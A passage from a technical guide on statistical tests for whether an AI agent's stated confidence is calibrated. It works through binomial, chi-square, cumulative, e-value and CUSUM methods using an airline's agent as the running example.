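Simulation is more reliable for such an agent. The airline can keep the stated confidences, draw a success or failure for each task with the stated probability, and calculate the debiased error of the simulated batch. If it does this 10,000 times, the 95th percentile of the simulated errors is a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, provided outcomes are independent. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar procedure that also redraws the confidences. The airline can also calculate a Wilson interval for the success rate at each confidence value. With five values, the 99% intervals will all contain their true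 rates at least about 95% of the time.

### Exact tests at each confidence value

When an agent repeats a few values, each value defines a small experiment with a known answer under calibration. Suppose it states 80%, 90% and 95% on 50 tasks each. To keep the overall false-alarm rate for the batch below 5%, the airline can allow each of three tests a third of that, 1.67%, and calculate the thresholds from binomial probabilities:

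| Stated confidence | Failures expected | Signal at | False-alarm rate | Power, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 17 or more | 1.4% | 32% |
| 90% | 5 | 11 or more | 0.9% | 42% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7 or more | 1.2% | 64% |

The overall false-alarm rate is 3.5%. The thresholds are valid at any sample size, and a rejection shows which confidence value is miscalibrated. The tests have lower power because each uses a third of the data and a third of the allowance for false alarms. Lee and colleagues used binomial tests in this way for image classifiers whose recalibrated scores took only a few values.

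The other main tests combine the three confidence values. The test from earlier compares total successes with total confidence. A grouped chi-square test squares the difference between observed and expected successes at each value, divides by the variance of that difference under calibration and sums the results. The log-odds test, which dates from 1958, fits the straight line from the odds function and checks whether its shift and scale both match a calibrated agent's. The table compares the tests' power on the same 150 tasks, using normal approximations for all but the binomial tests.

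| Test (false-alarm rate at most about 5%) | Overconfident by 10 points at all three values | Overconfident by 10 points at 90% only | Overconfident by 10 points at 90%, underconfident by 10 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total successes | 96% | 38% | 5% |
| Log-odds line | 94% | 28% | 34% |
| Separate binomial tests | 86% | 43% | 42% |
| Grouped chi-square | 93% | 49% | 67% |

The test of the total is the most powerful when every gap has the same sign, but it is useless when the gaps cancel. The grouped test has only 3 points less power in the first case and does best in the other two. Unlike the first and third tests in the table, it also responds to underconfidence, so the airline has to check the signs of the differences before interpreting the signal.

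### The log-odds test and its relatives

The log-odds test has a convenient form that requires no curve fitting. Let p be the stated confidence on a task, x its log-odds, and x̄ the average of x with each task weighted by p(1−p). The test statistic is

(Σ(Y − p))² / Σp(1−p) + (Σ(x − x̄)(Y − p))² / Σ(x − x̄)²p(1−p)

The first part is the square of z from the test of the total. The second is large if the gap changes steadily with confidence, as it does for an agent whose confidences are too extreme. For a calibrated agent, the sum roughly follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. The airline's twenty tasks give 1.37 + 0.34 = 1.71, which is below 5.99, so there is no sign of miscalibration. The test requires the agent to state at least two different confidence values, and the second part is much more informative when those values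 are spread out.

A straight line is a poor fit for a fault confined to the middle of the range, which explains the 28% in the table. In *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) call this a blind spot and recommend the GiViTI test, which replaces the line with a flexible polynomial and shows where on the scale the predictions are miscalibrated. If an agent states only three confidence values, a quadratic passes through all three success rates, so the polynomial has no advantage over the grouped chi-square test. The GiViTI test is more useful when the agent states many different values.

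They also describe Spiegelhalter's test, a common check that doesn't require grouping the tasks. It multiplies each task's difference between outcome and confidence p by 1 − 2p, then adds up the results. A task at 95% therefore counts more than twice as much as one at 70%, and a task at 50% doesn't count at all. On the airline's twenty tasks the test gives a z of 1.35, compared with 1.17 for the unweighted total. It is a reasonable choice if errors at high confidence matter most, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel.

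### Hosmer–Lemeshow and the choice of groups

Medical researchers usually run the grouped chi-square test in a form that Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed, with the predictions sorted into ten groups of similar risk:

C = Σ (observed successes − expected successes)² / (n_g · p_g · (1 − p_g))

where n_g is the size of group g and p_g is its mean confidence. They compare C with a chi-square distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. This rule applies to a model that somebody has fitted to the same data. Nobody fitted the agent's confidences to the graded tasks, so the airline should use one degree of freedom per group. The difference matters. For the airline's twenty tasks in four groups, C is 3.46, which gives a p-value of 0.48 with four degrees of freedom and 0.18 with two.

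The result also depends heavily on where the groups begin and end. Suppose an agent produces these 200 graded tasks:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes expected | Successes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 50 | 43.0 | 48 |
| 89% | 50 | 44.5 | 40 |
| 91% | 50 | 45.5 | 41 |
| 94% | 50 | 47.0 | 50 |

With one group from 85% to 90% and another from 90% to 95%, the differences nearly cancel within each group, and the p-value is 0.84. If the airline keeps the groups 5 points wide but moves the boundaries to 87.5% and 92.5%, the 89% and 91% tasks fall into one group with 9 successes fewer than expected, and the p-value is 0.001. An analyst who tried several groupings could therefore choose which result to report. Giving every confidence value its own group removes that choice and gives a p-value of 0.0025.

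Despite these problems, Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that most applied researchers still report only this test, largely because their software includes it. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared it with more than twenty others in simulations with 10,000 repetitions per scenario, and five tests, including GiViTI, were consistently more powerful. The simulated models fail because their regressions omit a term, so the exact ranking may not apply to an agent's stated confidence.

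### Adding up differences in order of confidence

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) describes a cumulative test that doesn't require grouping the tasks. The test sorts them by stated confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence. If the agent is calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. It falls steadily at confidence levels where the agent is overconfident and rises where the agent is underconfident.

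For the airline's twenty tasks, the running total is +0.2 after the tasks at 70%, −0.8 after those at 80%, −2.0 after those at 90% and −1.85 at the end. Two statistics summarize this path, its largest distance from zero (2.0 successes) and its range from highest to lowest point (2.2 successes). The range equals the largest total difference over any unbroken stretch of confidences, and here that stretch is the tasks at 80% and 90%.

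To judge their size, the airline divides both by √V, the standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated agent. Here √V is 1.58, which gives 1.26 and 1.39. In large batches from a calibrated agent, the two statistics average 1.25 and 1.60, and they exceed 2.24 and 2.50 about 5% of the time. The airline's results therefore look typical of a calibrated agent, although twenty tasks are too few for these limits to be accurate.

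Cumulative tests are good at detecting a fault that covers a continuous range of confidence, wherever the range lies, even if an opposite fault elsewhere cancels it in the total. They are weaker when the gap changes sign from one confidence level to the next, because the running total never moves far from zero. They are also somewhat less powerful than a test of the total when the fault is uniform. Detecting a 10-point gap at 90% takes about 100 tasks with a test based on the running total's largest distance from zero, compared with 86 for a two-sided test of the total.

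Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the cumulative statistics separate any fixed miscalibrated curve from a calibrated one. A grouped ECE doesn't do this if the groups keep narrowing while the number of tasks in each stays limited, because the noise never goes away. Their theory assumes that all confidences differ. If the agent repeats values, the order of tied tasks is arbitrary, and it is safer to read the cumulative total only after the last task at each value and to find the threshold by simulation.

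### Why no test can detect every fault

Lee and colleagues prove that if an agent can state any confidence and its calibration curve can be any continuous function, no test can reliably detect a calibration error of 10 points, however many tasks it uses. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of detecting the error when the curve is the hardest one to detect.

To see why, divide the confidence range into a billion tiny intervals and toss a coin for each. In intervals that get heads, the agent succeeds 10 points more often than it says, and in those that get tails, 10 points less often. Its true calibration error is 10 points. But if the airline grades 1,000 tasks, the chance that any two fall into the same interval is about one in 2,000. Unless that happens, each task has its own coin, so its chance of success, averaged over heads and tails, is exactly the stated confidence,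 and the data look just like a calibrated agent's.

A test that signals on 5% of calibrated agents will therefore signal on about 5% of these agents, on average over the coin tosses, and for at least one pattern of tosses it will signal no more often than that average. Replacing the jumps with very steep slopes makes the curve continuous without changing the argument. With more tasks, the same argument works with narrower intervals. This is consistent with the result for cumulative tests, because that result concerns one fixed curve and a growing number of tasks, whereas here the curve can be more jagged for each new sample size.

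An agent that states only a few confidence values avoids the problem, because tasks accumulate at each value and the binomial tests will eventually detect any gap. Rounding confidence to the nearest 5% has the same effect, provided that the airline acts on the rounded number.

For finely graded confidences, testing becomes possible if the gap can't change too quickly. The usual assumption, called Hölder smoothness, is that for two confidences x and y,

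|gap at x − gap at y| ≤ L · |x − y|^s

for some constant L and an exponent s between 0 and 1. (Larger values of s restrict the curve's derivatives instead.) With s = 1 and L = 2, for example, the gap can change by at most 2 points for each point of confidence.

The smallest detectable error follows from a trade-off. With K groups, a gap that changes sign within each group cancels out, but smoothness limits the size of such a gap to about 1/K^s. With more groups, less can hide, but the noise in the debiased squared error grows in proportion to √K/n. The two balance when 1/K^(2s) is about √K/n, which gives

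K ≈ n^(2/(4s+1)) and smallest detectable error ≈ n^(−2s/(4s+1))

up to constants that depend on the curve and on the required power. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this rate, and that their own test, T-Cal, achieves it when confidences are spread fairly evenly.

| Smoothness | Number of groups grows as | Smallest detectable error shrinks as | Tasks needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
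| s = 0.5 (rough) | n^0.67 | n^−0.33 | 8 times as many |
| s = 1 (limited slope) | n^0.40 | n^−0.40 | 5.7 times as many |
| Average gap only | one group | n^−0.50 | 4 times as many |

In simulations with a known s and up to 10,000 predictions, T-Cal detected rapidly alternating gaps that both the log-odds test and a test with a fixed number of groups missed. In practice s is unknown, so a second version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more groups and divides the false-alarm rate among these tests, which reduces power only slightly.

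A classifier with a lower ECE can fail a calibration test while one with a higher ECE passes. Lee and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier in several ways and evaluated the versions on 8,000 images. A version with an ECE of 1.84 points passed, and a version with an ECE of 1.57 points failed. The failing version's scores took only a few distinct values, so they used binomial tests for it, which can have more power than a test for finely graded scores.

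### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

Jagged curves are not a problem under a different definition of error. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, measure how far an agent's confidences would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. Suppose an agent states 89.9% on half its tasks and succeeds on all of them, and states 90.1% on the other half and succeeds on 80% of them. Its true calibration error is 10.1 points. But changing every confidence to 90% would make it calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.1 points. The coin-toss agents are also close to calibrated, because their gaps cancel over tiny ranges of confidence. If an agent's confidences are off by 10 points in the same direction everywhere, its distance is still 10 points, because its average confidence has to move that far.

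Testing this distance requires no assumption about smoothness. Detecting a distance of e takes a number of tasks proportional to 1/e², the same rate as for an average gap. Hu and colleagues prove that detecting the same error with several common versions of the ECE takes at least about 1/e^2.5 tasks. Leaving out constants, an error of 5 points corresponds to 400 tasks for the distance and about 1,800 for the ECE, and an error of 2 points to 2,500 and about 17,700. They guarantee only that the test gives the right answer two times in three. Repeating it on fresh batches and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable but requires more tasks.

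Their fast test calculates the smooth calibration error, which is always within a constant factor of the distance. Each task gets a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on its stated confidence and can't change faster than the confidence does. The test multiplies each task's weight by the difference between its outcome and confidence, then averages the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can give. A jagged curve has a low error because the weights can't change sign quickly enough to follow it.

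Whether this is the right measure depends on how the airline uses the confidences. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks when it reports 80% confidence and on 80% when it reports 90%, and it reports the two equally often. Changing every confidence to 85% would make it calibrated, so the distance is at most 5 points, but the true calibration error is 10 points. An airline that checks only tasks with confidence below 85% would be checking the half more likely to succeed.

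### Which methods to use at each sample size

The table assumes an agent that repeats a few confidence values, and the methods in each row are in addition to those in the rows above. The last two columns are calculated from the sample-size formula for detecting overconfidence at a stated confidence of 90%, with 80% power. The final column assumes five equally common confidence values, each tested at a 1% false-alarm rate. It is only a rough guide in the top row, where each value has ten tasks.

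| Graded tasks | What to report | Which tests to run | Smallest detectable average gap | Smallest detectable gap at one of five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Average gap with an interval; no ECE | Total successes, with exact probabilities | 12 points | 35 points |
| 200 | Success rate and Wilson interval at each common value | Exact binomial tests at each value | 6 points | 17 points |
| 1,000 | Debiased squared error; V-ECE with a simple curve | Grouped chi-square with one group per value; log-odds line | 2.4 points | 7 points |
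| 5,000 | V-ECE with a flexible curve; the interval of Sun and colleagues if confidences are finely graded | Cumulative test or T-Cal if confidences are finely graded | 1.1 points | 3 points |

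## Testing after every task without piling up false alarms

The fixed-batch tests keep their false-alarm rate only if the airline decides in advance how many tasks to grade and then tests once. Few companies that use an agent every day would wait that long. Someone will check the results each week, or after a bad afternoon, and act as soon as they look bad enough.

Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, measured the effect of repeated testing on a test for models that predict patients' risks. In simulations with a calibrated model, testing the accumulated record once gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. Testing ten times as the record grew raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 21%. Using a 0.5% significance level for each test lowered that chance to 3%.

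### Why repeated looks add up

Ten tests on separate batches would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Ten looks at one growing record give fewer, because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. For a two-sided z-test at 5%, repeated after equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

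If an airline never stops testing, the chance of a false alarm from a perfectly calibrated agent keeps rising towards 100%. After 10,000 tasks, the shortfall from the first 100 is still in the total, but √V is ten times as large as it was after 100, so those tasks contribute only a tenth of their old z. The new z is therefore almost independent of the earlier one and has its own 5% chance of a signal. The same is true after a million tasks and after each further hundredfold increase.

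Waiting until a planned end date to check the data can also cause problems. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, she can't use an ordinary test, because she chose to stop based on the data. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may cancel the first, and the test will miss both.

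### The evidence from one task

A different kind of test allows the airline to look as often as it likes. It starts with a rival to the agent's stated confidence. If the agent states a confidence p, the airline picks another probability of success, q, that it suspects is closer to the truth. After grading the task, it divides the probability of the outcome under q by its probability under p. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, write this as

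E = q/p if the task succeeds

E = (1−q)/(1−p) if it fails

If an agent reports 90% confidence and the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 80% of the time, a success gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and a failure gives 0.2/0.1 = 2. Failures therefore count as evidence against the agent's 90% figure, and successes count slightly in its favour.

If the agent is calibrated, the task succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1−p, so the mean of E is

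p·(q/p) + (1−p)·((1−q)/(1−p)) = q + (1−q) = 1

This holds for any q. A non-negative quantity whose mean is at most 1 under calibration is called an e-value. If someone who doubts the agent bets $1 at odds that would be fair if the stated confidence were right, E is the amount they have after the bet. When the agent is calibrated, they can't make money on average, whatever q they choose.

### Multiplying over tasks

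The doubter now reinvests everything in the next task, so the evidence after n tasks is the product of n e-values. The airline's agent stated 90% confidence on each of eight tasks and failed two. Against a rival success rate of 80%, the product is 0.889^6 × 2^2 = 1.97, so the doubter has roughly doubled the original stake.

Tasks with different stated confidences can go into the same product if each has its own rival. The pure shift with d = 4/9 is a convenient choice, since it turns 90% into 80%, 80% into 64%, 70% into 51% and 95% into 89%. For the airline's twenty tasks, it gives

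| Stated confidence | Success multiplies by | Failure multiplies by | Successes, failures | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.727 | 1.636 | 3, 1 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 1.800 | 3, 2 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 0.889 | 2.000 | 6, 2 | 1.97 |
| 95% | 0.941 | 2.118 | 3, 0 | 0.83 |

Multiplying the last column gives 1.7, which is very weak evidence of overconfidence.

If the agent is calibrated, the next factor has a mean of 1 whatever the record so far, so the mean of the product stays at 1 after every task. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale. The product itself typically falls below 1. For example, a calibrated agent that says 90% and fails ten tasks in 100, as expected, ends with a product of 0.03. The mean stays at 1 because rare runs of bad luck make the product large.

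### Ville's inequality

Ville proved in 1939 that these rare runs are limited. If the agent is calibrated, then for any false-alarm rate α,

Pr(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. The airline can compare the product with this threshold after every task for as long as it uses the agent, and the chance that a calibrated agent ever sets off the alarm is at most 5%.

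To prove this, suppose the doubter stops betting as soon as the product reaches 20 and keeps the money. Stopping doesn't change the mean, which is still 1 after any number of tasks. If the product has reached 20 by then with probability P, those cases contribute at least 20P to the mean. The other cases contribute zero or more, so 20P can't exceed 1, and P is at most 5%. This limit holds for every number of tasks, so the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%.

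A test with this property is anytime-valid. Its guarantee is also exact with any number of tasks. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) notes that older tests for forecasts with dependent outcomes are valid only approximately, in large samples. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) cites a proof that, in a formal sense, every sequential test worth using compares a process of this kind with 1/α, so there is little point in looking for a cleverer kind of threshold.

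Testing after every task requires a stricter threshold at any given moment than a single test does. The table compares a single test at the 5% level with the product, for an agent that states 90% confidence and an alternative hypothesis that it succeeds 80% of the time.

| Graded tasks | Failures expected | A single test signals at | The product reaches 20 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
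| 50 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 200 | 20 | 28 | 33 |

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the agent says 90% and really succeeds 80% of the time. Products are easier to follow as sums of logarithms. A success adds ln(0.889) = −0.118 and a failure adds ln(2) = 0.693, so the average task adds

0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.0444

The alarm goes off when the logarithm of the product reaches ln(20) = 3.00. The logarithm grows by an average of 0.0444 per task, so the expected time to alarm is about 3.00/0.0444, or 67 tasks. The true average is a little longer, about 73, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually takes the product past 20 rather than exactly to 20.

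If the airline happens to choose the true success rate as its rival, the same calculation works for other gaps. At a stated confidence of 90%, the expected time is about 19 tasks for a 20-point gap, 245 for a 5-point gap and 1,425 for a 2-point gap. These are close to the fixed-batch figures of 20, 253 and 1,471 only by coincidence, since those are the numbers of tasks that give an 80% chance of a signal and these are average waiting times. Individual waits vary enormously. For the 10-point gap, half of all alarms come within about 53 tasks and 80% within about 103, but roughly one in twenty takes almost 200.

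So an airline that wants 80% power should plan for 103 tasks instead of the 78 that a single exact test needs. But if it stops at the alarm or after 103 tasks, whichever comes first, it grades about 58 tasks on average. In simulations of a different problem, *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) also found that anytime-valid tests required a larger planned sample than fixed-size tests with the same power, but that the average sample they used was no larger and sometimes smaller.

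No test with the same guarantee can be much faster. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that when the permitted false-alarm rate α is very small, the expected number of tasks before an alarm is at least ln(1/α) divided by the best possible growth per task. The product achieves that limit when the rival equals the true success rate. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that with a constant rival, the procedure is equivalent to the sequential probability ratio test that Wald published in the 1940s, without the lower boundary at which his test stopped and accepted the hypothesis.

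### Choosing the rival success rate

The airline doesn't know the true success rate, and a poor choice of rival can cost a lot of time. These are the expected times to alarm, without the small correction for overshooting, when the agent says 90%:

| True success rate | Rival of 85% | Rival of 80% | Rival of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 245 | 777 | usually never |
| 80% | 85 | 67 | 160 |
| 70% | 37 | 24 | 19 |

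A rival that is too extreme does the most damage. With a rival of 70%, each failure triples the product and each success reduces it by 22%. If the true rate is 85%, the product almost always shrinks towards zero because the average logarithm of each e-value is −0.049, even though the mean is 0.85 × 0.778 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.11. A gambler with an advantage can lose money in the same way by staking too much on every bet. For this reason Henzi and colleagues, like most of the literature, judge an e-value by the average of its logarithm. A rival can also be too timid. In the extreme case, q = p and every factor is 1. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses this constant bet as an example of a monitor that is valid but never accumulates evidence.

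One solution is to test against several rival success rates at once. The airline calculates a separate product for each rate and averages them. For a calibrated agent, this average also has a mean of 1, so the threshold stays at 20. Suppose the rival rates are 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%, and the agent fails 20 of its first 100 tasks. The four products are 34, 85, 42 and 6, and their average is 42, which is above the threshold.

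The average is never less than a quarter of the largest product, so the alarm sounds by the time that product reaches 80. If the true rate is 80%, this delays the alarm by at most about ln(4)/0.0444, or 31 tasks. In the example, the average is about half the largest product, so the delay is about 16 tasks. For an agent that states many different confidences, the airline can use a grid of shifts d instead. Adding rival rates above the stated confidence lets the test detect underconfidence too, with a similar added delay.

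The airline can instead learn the rival from the agent's record. It can base q for each task on that task's stated confidence and on earlier outcomes, but it has to fix q before it knows how that task went. Otherwise, it could choose q to match the outcome.

If the learned rival is the success rate so far, it is 100% when the agent has succeeded on every task. The next failure then multiplies the product by zero, and it stays at zero. Henzi and colleagues avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to the record. After six successes in eight tasks, the rival is 6.5/9 = 72%. Arnold and colleagues set the first ten e-values to 1 while the record builds up. For methods that could give a zero, they also hold back a proportion 1/t of the stake at task t.

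For the agent that says 90% and succeeds 80% of the time, testing with a learned rival and the half-and-half adjustment would take roughly 115 tasks on average instead of 67, because learning takes time. But the airline wouldn't have to guess the size or direction of the gap. A grid is better if the airline has a fair idea of which gaps matter, as it would after working out its break-even point.

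### The e-value Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Henzi and colleagues test the hypothesis that forecasts are calibrated against a whole calibration curve learned from the data. Their test replaces the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose result can change completely with the choice of groups. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, so nobody has to choose groups.

They prove that an ideal version of the test will eventually detect essentially any kind of miscalibration, even when the curve falls in places. That version averages over every possible order of the data, which is impractical for more than a few observations. The practical version splits the data at random, fits the curve to one part, calculates the product on the other, and averages the results over many splits.

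Simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 predictions compared the e-value test with the classical test using ten groups. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per test, the classical test gave false alarms in 4.5% to 6.2% of 1,000 runs. The e-value test gave them in at most 1.0%, but it was also less powerful. When it used the true success rates as the alternative to the predictions, its power was comparable to the classical test's, so most of the loss came from splitting the data and estimating the calibration curve. The paper concludes that the e-value test reliably detects slight miscalibration with more than 2,000 observations and has lower power with fewer.

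They also applied both tests to a model that predicts credit card defaults in Taiwan, using 6,000 customers. The e-value for the original model was 7 × 10²⁸, and the classical test also indicated that the model was miscalibrated. After they recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression, the e-value was 20.04, just over the threshold. A smoother recalibration lowered it to 6.1. The classical test was inconclusive for both recalibrated versions because its result depended on how the groups were formed. Across 80 reasonable groupings, its p-values ranged from almost 0 to 0.91 for the isotonic version and from almost 0 to 0.53 for the smoother one.

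This test is too weak for an airline with a few hundred graded tasks. It also isn't designed for checking after every task, because it splits a finished batch at random. Henzi and colleagues suggest that it should be possible to update the curve as outcomes arrive, but they leave the proof of that version's power to later work. The airline can still use the idea by learning a single number from past tasks, such as the shift d, instead of a whole curve.

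### Evidence that rises and then falls

An alarm remains valid even if the product of e-values later drops. Arnold and colleagues show why this matters by testing weather forecasts for 22 German stations on about five years of data. Their tests compare the outcome with a whole forecast distribution rather than a single probability, but they multiply e-values in the same way and learn the rival from past data.

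The wind-speed forecasts at Schwerin were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed around the end of 2011, and the record over the full period looked well calibrated. By the time of the change, the product had exceeded 10 million, a level that a calibrated forecaster would have at most a one in 10 million chance of ever reaching. The learned rival then predicted the wrong kind of error, and the product ended close to zero. A falling product is therefore not proof of good calibration. At Helgoland, the product for temperature forecasts rose in the first half of each year but not in the second, which pointed to a seasonal fault.

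*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) found similar episodes in economics. One family of forecasting models was systematically overconfident, with pronounced failures in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area during the surge in inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole sample often missed such failures.

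The airline should therefore act as soon as the product reaches 20, rather than wait for its final value. In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that their e-values had similar power to established tests if testing could stop at the first crossing, and lower power if only the final value counted. If the agent performs well early on, the product can also shrink almost to zero before a fault begins. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that a bet that starts before a change uses up its capital on the earlier data.

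### Dependent tasks and late outcomes

The proof never assumes that tasks are independent. It needs only that each stated confidence is right given the record so far:

Pr(Y = 1 | this task's stated confidence, earlier confidences and outcomes) = stated confidence

If this holds, the next factor has a mean of 1 after any history. *Bet on Features* (2026) proves the same for a wider class of bets, as long as each bet depends only on past data. Suppose the booking system goes down and half of all tasks fail that afternoon. The outcomes will be strongly clustered, but if the agent notices the errors and lowers its confidence to 50%, each confidence is still right and the guarantee still holds.

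It fails if the agent doesn't take the shared cause into account. Suppose each customer session has two tasks, the agent states 90% on both, and they always succeed or fail together. The agent is right 90% of the time. But after the first task fails, the second is certain to fail, whatever the agent says. With a rival of 80%, the mean of the product over one session is

0.9 × 0.889² + 0.1 × 2² = 1.11

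After 20 sessions, the average product is about 8 instead of 1, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the false alarms to 5%.

The airline can fix this by averaging the e-values within each session and multiplying only across sessions. In the example, the session's factor is 0.889 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 1. The tasks in a session can then depend on one another in any way, but a session of ten tasks contributes only one factor, so the evidence grows more slowly. Grading one randomly chosen task per session achieves the same with less work.

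Late outcomes cause a similar problem. When the agent states a confidence, many earlier tasks are still ungraded, so it can't learn from their failures. If those tasks share a cause of failure with the new one, the product isn't valid. For outcomes that arrive h steps late, Arnold and colleagues run h separate products, each using every h-th observation, and average the highest value that each has reached. The alarm threshold is multiplied by e·ln(h), where e is about 2.718. If the airline waits four weeks for each grade and grades twenty tasks a week, h is 80. The threshold rises from 20 to about 238, and each product gains only one task every four weeks. This would be far too slow, but it is unnecessary if tasks for different customers fail for unrelated reasons, because the confidences are then right whether or not the earlier outcomes are known.

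Mistaken grades are more dangerous for a permanent monitor than for a single test, because even a small bias in the grades accumulates. The grader with 5% errors in each direction turns a calibrated agent's 90% into a recorded 86%. With a rival of 85%, the product would then set off a false alarm after about 394 tasks on average. The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this, because it only covers alarms caused by chance.

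### Stated confidence of 0 or 100%

If an agent states 100% and fails, the e-value is (1−q)/0, which is infinite. One such failure ends the test, because a calibrated agent that says 100% never fails. The same applies to a success at a stated 0%.

This is logically correct but awkward in practice, because many language models often report 100% confidence when it may only be above 99.5%. A single grading error would also be enough to cause a false alarm. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of successes, an agent that reports 100% confidence on 50 tasks and completes them all has a 64% chance of at least one recorded failure.

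Henzi and colleagues exclude these confidences from their theory. Exact zeros and ones cause a similar problem for the tests of Arnold and colleagues, who note that most datasets contain some, for example because of rounding. Arnold and colleagues ignore these values by setting the e-value to 1, which keeps the test valid because a factor of 1 has a mean of 1. They reason that a few omissions won't matter and that frequent ones would make a formal test unnecessary. But ignoring every task on which an agent states 100% confidence could hide its worst overconfidence.

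A better compromise is to treat 100% as 99.5%, as long as the airline decides this before seeing the outcomes. With a rival of 95%, a success then multiplies the product by 0.955 and a failure multiplies it by 10. One failure sets off the alarm only if the product is already at least 2, but two failures in the first few tasks are enough. The airline is then testing whether the agent succeeds at least 99.5% of the time when it says 100%, which is probably what the airline wants to know.

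### Compared with a fixed schedule of looks

Medical researchers have long planned for repeated looks. In a group sequential trial, they fix the number of interim analyses and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them. Ebrahim's ten looks at 0.5% each are a simple example. Their total false-alarm rate was 3% instead of 5% because the looks share data, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. For a two-sided z-test with ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.1% per look gives a total of 5%. Another common scheme, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, is very strict at the first looks and close to an ordinary test at the last.

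*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares such designs with e-values. The e-value threshold stays the same at every look, and nobody has to plan the number of looks. A fixed schedule requires more planning but fewer tasks. For a two-sided z-test with 80% power, five looks with equal thresholds raise the maximum sample by about 23% compared with a single test, and five O'Brien–Fleming looks by about 3%. The product with a well-chosen rival of 80% raised it by about 32%, from 78 tasks to 103, and an airline that has to learn the rival would need more tasks than that.

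A schedule therefore suits a trial period with a known end, such as a three-month pilot with a test at the end of each month. It becomes invalid if the airline adds an extra test after a bad week or extends the pilot because the result was nearly significant, unless the design allowed for such changes. E-values suit an agent that stays in use indefinitely. The airline can test after every task, skip a month or keep grading after an inconclusive result, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment stays below 5%.

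## Detecting that calibration has changed since deployment

An agent can be calibrated when the airline starts using it and become overconfident months later, for example after a change to the booking system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that testing before release is therefore not enough and that users also need to monitor a deployed system for change points, the moments when its behaviour shifts.

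The running product of e-values could do this job, since its 5% limit on false alarms covers the whole deployment. But it is slow to notice a late change, because new failures must first outweigh all the good behaviour before them. Take the agent that states 90%, tested against a rival success rate of 80%. While it is calibrated, the average task changes the logarithm of the product by

0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.037

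After 500 such tasks, the logarithm averages −18.3. If the success rate then drops to 80%, the logarithm rises by 0.0444 per task and takes about 480 tasks to reach 3.0. A test started on the day of the change would need 67. If the airline grades 20 tasks a day, the original test takes 24 days to detect the drop and the new one takes between three and four. If the drop came after a full year of good calibration, the original test would need another ten months to detect it.

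### A running total that cannot fall below zero

The classic remedy is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, from 1954. It adds up the same logarithms but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so later failures never have to cancel out a negative total built up during good behaviour. Franck and colleagues adapted it to calibration by generalizing a chart from 2000 that monitors surgical results and adjusts for how ill the patients were.

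The chart needs a specific rival to the stated confidence x, and Franck and colleagues use their odds function g(x), with a shift d and a scale c. Each graded task gets the score

W = ln( g(x)/x ) if it succeeds

W = ln( (1−g(x))/(1−x) ) if it fails

and the total after task t is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t), starting from S_0 = 0

With d = 4/9 and c = 1, a failure on a task with 90% stated confidence adds 0.69 to the chart's running total, and a success subtracts 0.12. At 70% confidence, a failure adds 0.49 and a success subtracts 0.32. Because these amounts depend on the stated confidence, tasks with different confidences can share one chart.

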